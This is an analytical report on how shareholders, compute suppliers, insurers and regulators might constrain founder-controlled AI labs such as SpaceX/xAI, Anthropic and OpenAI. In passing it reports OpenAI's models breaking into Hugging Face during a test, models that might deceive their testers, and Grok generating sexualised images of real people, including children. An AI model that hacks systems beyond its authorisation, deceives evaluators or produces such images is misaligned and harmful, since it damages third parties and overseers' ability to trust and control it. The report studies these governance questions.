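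A dangerous training run may not involve a conflict of interest. A plaintiff would therefore do better to sue the founder as a director or chief executive, the roles in which the founder would have ordered the run, than as controlling shareholder.

Under Delaware's March 2025 amendments, a shareholder without a majority of the votes or the right to choose most of the board counts as a controller only with at least a third of the votes and managerial power. Musk's 22 per cent of Tesla would fall short. Controllers, in their role as controllers, no longer owe damages for carelessness. The amendments also limit most shareholder requests for records to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. The law scholar Roy Shapira argued in 2021 that access to internal documents was a main reason oversight suits had revived. Shareholders could still learn from minutes that a lab's board never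 discussed safety, but they usually could not get a founder's messages dismissing a researcher's warning.

Texas and Nevada give founders more protection, and both strengthened it in 2025.

| Question | Delaware | Texas | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a controlling shareholder owe duties? | Yes, mainly over conflicts of interest | Courts have generally not recognised a formal duty to minority shareholders | Only a narrow duty not to use undue influence over directors or officers for a special benefit |
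| What must a suit against directors or officers prove? | Bad faith, for an oversight claim | Fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law | For damages, intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law |
| How large a stake does a derivative suit need? | One share | Up to 3 per cent, if a listed company adopts the rule | No minimum percentage |

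The Texas standard does not mention oversight, so a plaintiff would have to persuade a court that consciously ignoring a danger counts as intentional misconduct. A knowing violation of a safety statute would fit the wording much better, so safety legislation would help SpaceX's shareholders too, if enough of them joined the suit.

Musk's other companies have already produced disputes over which state's courts should hear such claims. Tesla, which also moved to Texas, faced a Delaware suit in 2024 from shareholders who said Musk had breached his duties by founding xAI and diverting staff and Nvidia chips to it. That suit concerns competition with Tesla, not safety. In April 2026 a court dismissed a fiduciary suit against Musk and Tesla's directors following the move, and the shareholders appealed (Price, 2026, *Tesla Shareholders Appeal Suit Dismissal Tied To Texas Move*). By September investors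 were asking Delaware's Supreme Court to keep three suits that a lower court had ruled belonged in Texas (Corso, 2026, *Tesla Investors Press Del. High Court To Keep Cases In State*). The suit over xAI may be one of the three. There appears to be no ruling in any of these states on an oversight claim about catastrophic AI risk.

SpaceX's structure may change again. Committees at SpaceX and Tesla were considering a merger in November but had not agreed on terms, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026). Eric Talley, a Columbia law professor cited by The Korea Times, said Tesla's incorporation in Texas could make the outcome of a legal challenge harder to predict.

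### Suing over a lab's public purpose

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue over how its directors balanced profit against its stated purpose, but a founder with enough votes may be able to remove that purpose. A Delaware company can give up public benefit status by majority vote. xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped that status by May 2024, according to a 2025 CNBC report.

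The best-known attempt to hold a lab to its founding mission is Musk's suit against OpenAI, which he brought as a co-founder and donor because OpenAI began as a charity without shareholders. In March 2025 the judge refused his request to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company while the case continued. In May 2026 a jury sided with OpenAI, finding that Musk had sued too late, Asianet Newsable reported. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

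### Whether a court could stop a run in time

A court can issue a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps matters as they are until trial. In Delaware, the plaintiff must show that they have a reasonable probability of winning, that irreparable harm would occur without the order, and that granting the order would do less harm than refusing it. A credible risk of catastrophe would make irreparable harm easy to show, but it would be difficult to show a probable win against directors whose decision was lawful.

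Delaware judges sometimes halt a merger within weeks, but a merger has an announced date and shareholders receive documents describing it. They would usually learn of a training run only after it had finished. A shareholder with a warning from inside the lab could ask for the board's minutes, but a dispute over those records can take months. A release is a better target for a lawsuit because labs often announce it in advance. An order against internal deployment would be harder to enforce, since the court would depend on the lab to report how its staff were using the model.

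Texas law requires a shareholder to send the company a written demand and normally wait 90 days before bringing a derivative suit. A 120-day training run would be three-quarters over before the suit began, even if the shareholder sent the demand on the first day. The law waives the wait if it would cause irreparable injury, but the injury must be to the company. SpaceX can also ask a court at the outset to rule that the directors reviewing the demand are independent. If the court agrees, shareholders would need new facts to contest the directors' independence.

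In Delaware, a charter clause that excuses careless directors from damages does not prevent an injunction against them. The Texas rule appears stricter, because according to SpaceX's prospectus a plaintiff must prove fraud, misconduct or a knowing violation to win any cause of action against a director or officer. An injunction would also need to bind Musk personally, because SpaceX's charter lets him run competing businesses and he could move the work to one of them.

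Damages come after the harm and go to the company rather than the victims. Musk owns just under half of SpaceX, so almost half the value of any damages he paid would return to him. Insurers often pay settlements in these suits, which weakens the deterrent further. The prospect of years of litigation may still persuade directors to ask for test results. Outside directors with less money and no control have more to fear from litigation than Musk does.

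Investors could avoid arguing about directors' motives by limiting the company's powers. Delaware and Texas both let a shareholder ask a court to stop an act that exceeds those powers. If a lab's charter gave it no power to start a run above a stated size without an independent evaluator's consent, a shareholder would only have to prove that the consent was missing. The suit would be against the company, so a minimum stake for derivative suits might not apply. Kent Greenfield, a law scholar, argued in 2001 that every illegal act is beyond a company's powers, which would let shareholders sue in the same way over a breach of a safety statute. But a founder would first have to accept the charter limit, and at SpaceX no such amendment could pass without Musk's votes.

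## The Colossus lease: what suppliers of computing power can switch off

A founder with money, staff and every vote still cannot train a model without compute, meaning chips and data centres. Many labs rent theirs, so the owner of the data centre could in principle turn the machines off. In May 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX leased a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to Anthropic, a competitor, and Musk claimed a right to take it back if Anthropic's AI did harm.

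### The terms of the lease

Anthropic announced on 6 May that it would use all of Colossus 1, which holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Two weeks later SpaceX disclosed the price in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The price also covered some capacity at Colossus 2, a newer and larger site.

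Musk described the deal differently on 28 May. He wrote on X that SpaceX had not committed to leasing out Colossus for years, Reuters reported. He said the lease was for 180 days, after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term because it "might need it back at some point".

The two accounts conflict less than they first appeared to. On 1 June SpaceX amended its prospectus so that the 90 days' notice could be given only after the first three months, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. The lease would therefore last at least about 180 days, and would run to May 2029 only if nobody cancelled.

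Musk wrote in a post that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity" (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). The companies' press release did not mention such a right, and it is unclear whether the contract contains one (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*).

Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has published the contract. The US securities regulator asked SpaceX why it had not filed the agreements, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026). SpaceX replied that its business did not substantially depend on them, since either side could leave on 90 days' notice and other customers would readily take the capacity. Anthropic attached 33 documents to its prospectus in October. The list of them in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9%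 interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) does not include a SpaceX agreement.

### What has happened since

The lease has grown, and for now it is harder to cancel.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the terms | Price | How either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX's prospectus | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | 90 days' notice |
| 28 May | Musk on X | Not stated | 180 days, then 90 days' notice |
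| 1 June | SpaceX's amended prospectus | Unchanged | 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, into 2029 | 90 days' notice once fixed periods end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver all the capacity in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Total spending could reach $120.5 billion at most. Notice cannot start before the fixed periods end, so the first agreement could not end before April 2027, and the second could not end before about the end of May.

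On 11 November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X, suggesting that Anthropic would not keep the SpaceX capacity beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the compute back but that he expected the opposite, according to the Chinese-language 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). A week later he said Anthropic had told him it would most probably want another 10 gigawatts, several times what SpaceX then had. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* noted that Anthropic had not announced such an order. By mid-November nobody had reported a cancellation notice, according to the Spanish-language Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

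Musk does not appear to have invoked the right to reclaim the compute on grounds of harm. After Anthropic disclosed the summer's security incidents, SpaceX kept supplying it with compute and agreed to provide more.

### How much Musk could stop with the lease

A 90-day notice period is about as long as a large training run. Meta disclosed that its Llama 3.1 405B model, released in 2024, took 30.8 million chip-hours on a cluster of more than 16,000 chips, or nearly 80 days if every chip ran without a break. If a supplier had given 90 days' notice on the first day, the run would have finished before Meta lost access to the chips. The fixed periods protected Anthropic for longer. A run that began on 1 December 2026 could continue on SpaceX's chips until April, at least 120 days later.

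Larger clusters make the notice period even less useful. In theory, 220,000 chips of the kind Meta used could do the same amount of computing in about six days, though labs mostly use bigger clusters to train bigger models.

A right to reclaim the chips because of harm would therefore give SpaceX new power only if it let the company act immediately or before the fixed periods ended. Once those periods end, Musk needs no reason to cancel, so he could do it because he disliked a model.

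The chips he would take back may not be used to train models. Anthropic planned to use the original capacity mainly to run Claude for its subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Losing it would first affect public use of models Anthropic had already released. Anthropic could choose to limit subscribers' use while continuing a training run on chips from Amazon or Google.

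Musk would also need to know that something was wrong. The owner of a data centre can measure how much power the chips draw, how many are in use and how much data moves between them. Lennart Heim and colleagues, who study how to regulate AI through computing power, argued in 2024 that cloud companies could often use such measurements to tell training apart from running a finished model, without reading the customer's code. The measurements would not reveal that a model had learned to deceive its testers. Musk wrote that before the deal he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff, asking how they made Claude good for humanity. He may have learned about their intentions that way, but he could not have learned the results of later tests.

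Willison presumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harming humanity. On 12 February Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" over alleged bias against several groups, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, but less than three months later he said nobody there had set off his "evil detector". He also sells a competing model, Grok, and would gain from an outage at Anthropic. If the contract does contain a harm clause, Anthropic could dispute Musk's reading of it in court, but perhaps only after losing the chips. Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater told Roytburg that the deal had an 80 per cent chance of lasting two years, and that the risk lay less in the provision than in who was running it.

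If Musk did cancel, Anthropic would struggle to replace the capacity quickly. It spent about $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5 billion on short-term compute, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic did not name the supplier. In the same quarter SpaceX earned about $5 billion from a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If these are the same payments, about half of Anthropic's compute spending went to SpaceX, but SpaceX would have supplied a smaller share of its computing power, because short-term capacity costs more.

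Anthropic has signed for much more capacity elsewhere, but much of it will arrive late. About $213.8 billion of its commitments could still end early or depended on conditions such as a supplier finding finance or a site. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of that by September 2027, and SpaceX could give notice months before then. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. Those plans might keep the company running but probably could not preserve all of its projects.

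Cancelling would also hurt SpaceX. The company now gets more than half of its income from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). SpaceX told the regulator that other customers would take the capacity, which is plausible while chips are scarce, but it would lose up to $3.1 billion for each month the machines were idle. It also could not easily use Colossus 1 for Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that connection delays and mismatched chips had made it hard to link the site to SpaceX's other data centres.

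The exit clause is more likely to be used to bargain over price. In November the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued that SpaceX could use it to demand two or three times the rent if data centres became scarce. Musk answered that it "works both ways", since his revenue would fall if compute became cheap, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX's Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it*. If Musk threatened to cancel, outsiders could not easily tell whether he was objecting on safety grounds or negotiating.

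### The rules cloud companies publish

Other suppliers have less freedom to cancel. Infobae reported that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. To cancel under those terms, a cloud company would have to show that the lab had broken its rules.

The large cloud providers publish standard rules, although a lab that spends billions can negotiate its own. Amazon Web Services (AWS) bans customers from breaking the law, attacking other people's systems, and encouraging violence or other serious harm. Its standard agreement lets it suspend a customer immediately on notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else, or could expose AWS to liability. Google normally gives a customer 24 hours to correct a violation but can suspend the service at once in some emergencies.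 Microsoft promises to suspend no more than is reasonably necessary.

Suspension is much faster than 90 days' notice and could interrupt a training run. But these rules cover what customers do to other people, so a lab that lawfully trains a dangerous model on chips it has paid for may break none of them. The rules apply more clearly once a model acts on the outside world. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and if they were running on a cloud company's machines, the bans on attacking other systems would have covered the break-in. No supplier appears to have suspended OpenAI over it.

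A supplier can also tell someone with more power what it knows, as Amazon did when it warned the US government about Claude Fable 5.

### Parler and Unit 8200

In January 2021 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, suspended the social network Parler. On 9 January, three days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would cut off service the next day. It had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence and concluded that Parler could not reliably remove such posts. Parler sued, arguing among other things that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. On 21 January a federal judge in Seattle refused to order AWS to restore service, finding that Parler had not denied breaking the rules and that the contract allowed AWS to act at once.

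Parler stayed offline for about five weeks, until it found another host. Amazon could act within a day partly because the posts were public, so it did not need to inspect private data. Parler was also a small customer. A lab that had to find tens of thousands of advanced chips would probably be out of action for longer, but its supplier would have much less evidence and would lose far more money.

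In 2025 Microsoft had to judge a customer's private use of its cloud. On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls there. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, ordered a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

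Microsoft took 50 days to act after the report, and the unit had reportedly been using the system since 2022. An earlier Microsoft review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, and the company learned what the unit was doing from journalists. Smith wrote that during the new review the company relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and did not look at the customer's data. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first story, before Microsoft switched off the service.

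A lab that knows a cut-off is coming can copy a trained model's weights, which fit on ordinary storage devices, and continue elsewhere. Cutting off computing power can interrupt a training run or make a model too expensive to offer to millions of people, but it cannot destroy the model or stop the lab from publishing the weights.

### When the founder owns the data centre

Musk does not rent Colossus 2 from a cloud provider. SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model there in May, according to its prospectus, as quoted in Willison (2026). The lease therefore gives Musk some power over Anthropic's work that nobody has over his. To stop a run at Colossus 2, an outsider would need to work through chip makers, financiers, power suppliers or SpaceX's own customers.

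Nvidia could refuse to sell SpaceX more chips, which would hold back later training runs but not a run on chips already in place. Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch and should not have one. It also invested in xAI in January 2026, so a refusal would damage its own investment. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, sells to designers such as Nvidia and does not deal with most labs directly. It stopped supplying the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 because US export rules required it to. Huawei's phone business suffered badly, but by 2023 it was selling a phone with an advanced chip made in China. Chip makers can influence a lab over years, and they have used this power mainly when a government told them to.

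Financiers may own some of the chips that a lab appears to own. In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced a $3.5 billion financing for a fund that would buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI. Valor, the firm of SpaceX director Antonio Gracias, runs the fund. The owner of leased equipment can usually take it back only if the customer stops paying or otherwise breaks the lease, and SpaceX has the money to pay.

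Suppliers that lend to a lab have an even stronger reason to keep it running, because cutting it off would endanger their own repayment. Broadcom, which supplies chips to Anthropic, agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent, Rijo reported. Interest on new notes rises from 9 to 13 per cent during a breach of the agreement.

Electricity is a more immediate constraint. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federal supplier, must approve any new customer that wants more than 100 megawatts. Musk's company avoided some of the wait by installing gas turbines. According to Willison, those at Colossus 1 at first ran without federal air permits because the company had classed them as temporary. In July 2026 plaintiffs asked a court to shut down the turbines that power Colossus 2, according to the Chinese-language 钛媒体's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险*. Such an order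 could halt a training run within days, faster than Musk's shareholders could. But the court would be ruling on permits and air pollution, so SpaceX could restart the turbines once it had the permits, however dangerous the model was.

Customers may have the most leverage over SpaceX. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, but can leave on 90 days' notice after the end of 2026. At full delivery, Google and Anthropic would together pay about $4 billion a month. Musk has reportedly told his engineers that revenue per chip matters more than benchmark scores, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, so he would have to take a threat to leave seriously. But both customers need the chips, and because they compete with Grok, they might breach competition law if they jointly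 demanded that SpaceX withhold a model.

### Making cloud companies check their customers

Governments could require cloud companies to use the powers those companies already have. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers, similar to the "know your customer" checks banks make, and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions in January 2025. Even if finalised, the rule would not have helped against an American founder, because it dealt with foreign customers.

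A California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough compute to train one of the biggest models, ask what the customer intended, and be able to shut down that customer's work promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

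Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies keep records of large training runs, check what customers claim about them, and cut customers off when a regulator requires it. This would solve one problem with the Colossus lease, since a public body, rather than the landlord, would judge the danger. It would also protect the landlord, who could otherwise be sued by the customer for acting or blamed by the public for doing nothing.

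Labs could try to avoid such a scheme by splitting a run among several providers so that each saw too little to report. Splitting the largest runs is difficult because the chips must exchange data constantly, and SpaceX could not easily connect even its own sites. Splitting is easier in reinforcement learning, where many separate machines can generate a model's practice attempts. Regulators would need to combine the providers' records to notice a split run.

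The cloud companies' own interests are a more serious difficulty. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop AI models, and Anthropic told investors that they might favour their own products when allocating computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A duty to inspect customers' work would give them a reason to look at a competitor's plans. Limiting the reports to chip counts, running time and identity would reduce that risk, but the reports would then contain little evidence of danger. Hosting companies have also raised concerns about the cost and warned that customers could move to providers abroad.

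Checks on customers would also miss a founder whose company supplies its own computing power. If the law treated SpaceX as the operator of Colossus 2, Musk's company would be responsible for reporting on itself and cutting off its own computing power. A regulator would need data directly from the site and legal power over something SpaceX does not control, such as the site's grid connection or its next delivery of chips.

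## Insurers' AI exclusions: whether refusing cover can stop a lab

An AI lab can usually train and release a model without insurance, so insurers usually can't stop it by refusing cover. They can shut down businesses that cannot operate without insurance, even if they hold no votes in those businesses. Since late 2025, US insurers have been preparing to exclude many AI-related harms from their policies.

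### How an insurer controls its customers

An insurer loses money when its customers are careless. It can charge risky customers more, make safety measures a condition of the policy, inspect their premises and refuse to renew. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and cities and states still adopt its model codes as law, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

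A few insurers already treat AI this way. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, covers the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers often price such policies by simulating how often a model makes mistakes, which amounts to an audit. An insurer can therefore demand test results that a lab's shareholders rarely see. If the lab lies to get the policy, the insurer may be able to refuse to pay.

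Insurers have a financial interest only in the harm they would have to pay for. Suppose a training run has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and the lab's policy pays at most $300 million. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the insurer's expected payout is only $3 million. Halving the risk would reduce the expected harm to the public by $500 million and the insurer's expected payout by $1.5 million. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving, it would matter little to the lab.

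### When a refusal would bind

An insurer's refusal to provide cover is powerful when a third party requires the insurance. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. In 2012 American and European sanctions cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply. No American law appears to require insurance to train or release an AI model.

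Lenders and landlords usually require insurance on a data centre, and a lab that lost this cover could breach its loan or lease. But these policies mainly protect the building and equipment against events such as fire, so the insurer has little reason to ask what the lab's models can do. Insurers are also eager to sell these policies. The broker Aon called AI data centres "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity", Hindustan Times reported. The cover a lab most needs may therefore be easy to get, however dangerous its models are.

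Business customers routinely refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers, so a bank or hospital could require a lab to hold liability cover. Yet CSIS found that even large customers accept terms from AI labs that they would reject from other suppliers, because so few companies sell the most capable models. OpenAI's standard terms cap its total liability to a business customer at what that customer paid over the previous 12 months. Even if customers insisted on insurance, they could withhold only the income from a released model.

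Directors have a personal interest in insurance because shareholders can sue them for ignoring dangers. A Delaware company generally cannot reimburse directors for settlements or judgments in derivative suits, so directors rely on the directors' and officers' insurance that the company buys for them. If insurers excluded AI-related claims from these policies, outside directors might refuse to serve until a lab changed its plans.

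A founder can sometimes replace the insurer. Tesla disclosed in April 2020 that it had not renewed its directors' insurance because the premiums were too high, and that Elon Musk had agreed to provide equivalent cover himself for a year. This protected the directors but made them financially dependent on the person they were supposed to supervise. Losing directors' insurance could therefore give a founder more power over the board. Since 2022 Delaware has also let companies cover their directors through a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself.

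The venture capitalist David Sacks, who sits on a White House AI task force, sees this insurance as a way to strengthen the voluntary agreement on internal controls that several AI companies signed in September 2026. He suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny directors cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. That would give directors a reason to fix reported problems, but also to discourage staff from putting problems in writing.

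### What insurers have excluded

Most business policies predate generative AI and do not mention it, so insurers may have to pay for AI losses they did not account for in their premiums. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkley's draft exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because an opponent claimed that AI was involved.

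The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms for US insurers. Its first generative-AI exclusions took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Two narrower forms remove only part of this cover. All three define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content such as text, images or code (Big I, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*), a definition that fits almost everything OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

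The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of the AI exclusions that subsidiaries of large insurers had requested. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

These filings permit insurers to exclude AI but do not show that they have done so. Bloomberg Law described the rollout as limited, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that if they imposed AI exclusions, it would advise clients to look elsewhere. Leading cyber insurers now expressly cover AI-related security failures. However, a policy that pays up to $5 million may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim, according to Infosecurity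 Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).

The exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI. If enough of these companies lost their cover, they might buy less AI, and labs would eventually lose income. But an exclusion for all generative AI applies equally to carefully tested models and recklessly developed ones, so it gives a lab no reason to be more careful than its competitors.

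### What cover OpenAI and Anthropic have

OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon, the Financial Times reported in October 2025. Another person gave a much lower figure, and everyone the Financial Times spoke to agreed that the cover was far too small for the possible claims, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025). OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money and creating a captive, an insurer that it would own. It had no captive at the time, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (Criddle and Harris, 2025). By then OpenAI had raised about $60 billion, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), which was 200 times the higher estimate of its cover.

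Anthropic's total cover is harder to establish. In September 2025 a judge gave preliminary approval to its $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had sued over copyright. Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 prospectus that insurance had not paid the full amount and that directors' and officers' insurance was becoming more expensive (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). It also warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

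This shortage of insurance has not stopped either lab. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), so it could have paid the whole settlement with a little over 1 per cent of that. Investors did not insist on better insurance either. Bloomberg Law noted that they reportedly ordered six times as many shares as Anthropic was offering.

George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover for these liabilities, but that such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Munich Re's AI policy pays at most $50 million.

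### After the hacking incidents of 2026

The summer's security incidents, including OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, exposed gaps in cyber insurance. Traditional policies assume unauthorised access, but an AI agent can cause a loss using access its owner gave it. In August MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording, according to Business Standard's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*.

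Verisk confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. OpenAI acknowledged 11 days later that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so that disclosure cannot have prompted the work. In October Verisk was still considering whether to introduce the exclusions.

The incidents also showed how little insurers know about the most capable models. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of its hacking abilities, and the restriction also kept out the people insurers rely on to evaluate models, according to Pocock of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. Restricting access to protect the public can therefore make a model harder to insure.

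No insurer is publicly known to have changed a lab's decision to train, use or release a model. OpenAI and Anthropic did not credit one in their accounts of their pauses that summer. An insurer could have demanded changes in private, but it would have had little leverage. OpenAI's $300 million of cover, if that figure is right, would pay for about three days of the computing power that Anthropic was due to rent from SpaceX once all of it was delivered.

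Timing would also have been a problem, because business policies usually run for a year and state laws often restrict early cancellation. A lab that renewed its cover in January could complete a 120-day training run by May, long before the insurer could next refuse cover.

### Nuclear power

Insurers came closer to stopping the American nuclear industry in the 1950s. They would not fully insure commercial reactors at any price the electricity companies could afford. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the companies' liability and had the federal government cover part of the risk.

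The operator of a large US reactor must show that it has liability cover before it can hold a licence. It buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, and Congress would decide how to pay for any further harm.

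This insurance is a condition of the licence, so an operator without cover cannot lawfully run a reactor. Insurers also reinforce the industry's own inspections. NEIL, a mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves, bases its premiums partly on the safety ratings an industry body gives operators.

But when insurers held back from covering nuclear power, the government removed the obstacle by capping liability. Something similar could happen with AI, since some industry officials have asked for a federal backstop, according to Hindustan Times. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare one for catastrophic losses, partly so that companies can adopt AI faster.

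A liability cap as low as the nuclear industry's could make a rich lab less careful, because the lab would be liable for much less than it could afford. Anthropic's $131 billion is about eight times the $16 billion that the whole nuclear industry would have to pay.

Nuclear accidents are also easier to insure than AI model failures because each accident happens at one known site, under one regulator, while a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. An Aon executive told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims arising from one AI provider's mistake.

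### Making insurance compulsory

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. If a lab could not legally start a large training run without cover, insurers could block the run by refusing to provide it. They would also have to examine the lab's safety work before deciding.

The law scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that the amount of insurance a lab must carry should depend on how much harm its model could do. He also proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that a lab would pay something for risks too large to insure before a catastrophe happened.

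Insurers have almost no record of losses to calculate premiums from. Losses so far range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada owed over wrong information from its chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, and none was a catastrophe. This is a serious but not decisive objection, since the first nuclear insurers also had little accident history. Rough premiums could still be useful if they were higher for more dangerous labs.

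However, poor information could make the insurers' checks superficial. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover and had enforced security requirements inconsistently. CSIS wants a national database of AI incidents, and it wants licensed independent organisations to verify what companies tell their insurers. This verification would matter most at a founder-controlled lab, where one person can decide what the insurer sees.

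A catastrophe could also cost more than all insurers together could pay. No lab could comply with a law requiring full cover, so it would amount to a ban on training large models. If the law required only as much cover as insurers sell, perhaps a few hundred million dollars, they would have little at stake. Cristian Trout, who studies AI insurance, proposed in 2024 that the government insure the uninsurable part and charge labs according to their risk. The fee would still give labs a financial reason to be careful, but a government that wanted rapid progress might set it too low.

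A founder can currently go without insurance and accept the risk. If insurance were compulsory, the founder might offer personal cover, as Musk did at Tesla, or use a captive insurer. For a refusal of cover to stop a lab, the law would have to require a policy from an insurer the founder does not control, and require it before training and internal deployment, not only before public release. A regulator or court would also need the power to halt a run without such a policy, because a fine might be trivial to a billionaire.

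## Grok's sexualised images: regulators acting after release

A government can fine a company or block its product without holding any voting shares. In January 2026 several governments put this kind of pressure on xAI, which Elon Musk controlled, after people used its chatbot Grok to post large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people on the social network X. xAI restricted the tool a little over two weeks after the surge began, but by then Grok had produced millions of images. Eleven months later, most of the official investigations had no public outcome.

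### What the tool produced

X users can ask Grok for things in public posts, and it replies publicly. In December 2025 xAI let all users generate and edit images, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Users could then ask Grok to alter photos of people without their consent. Many asked it to undress people, including children, or to put them in sexual poses.

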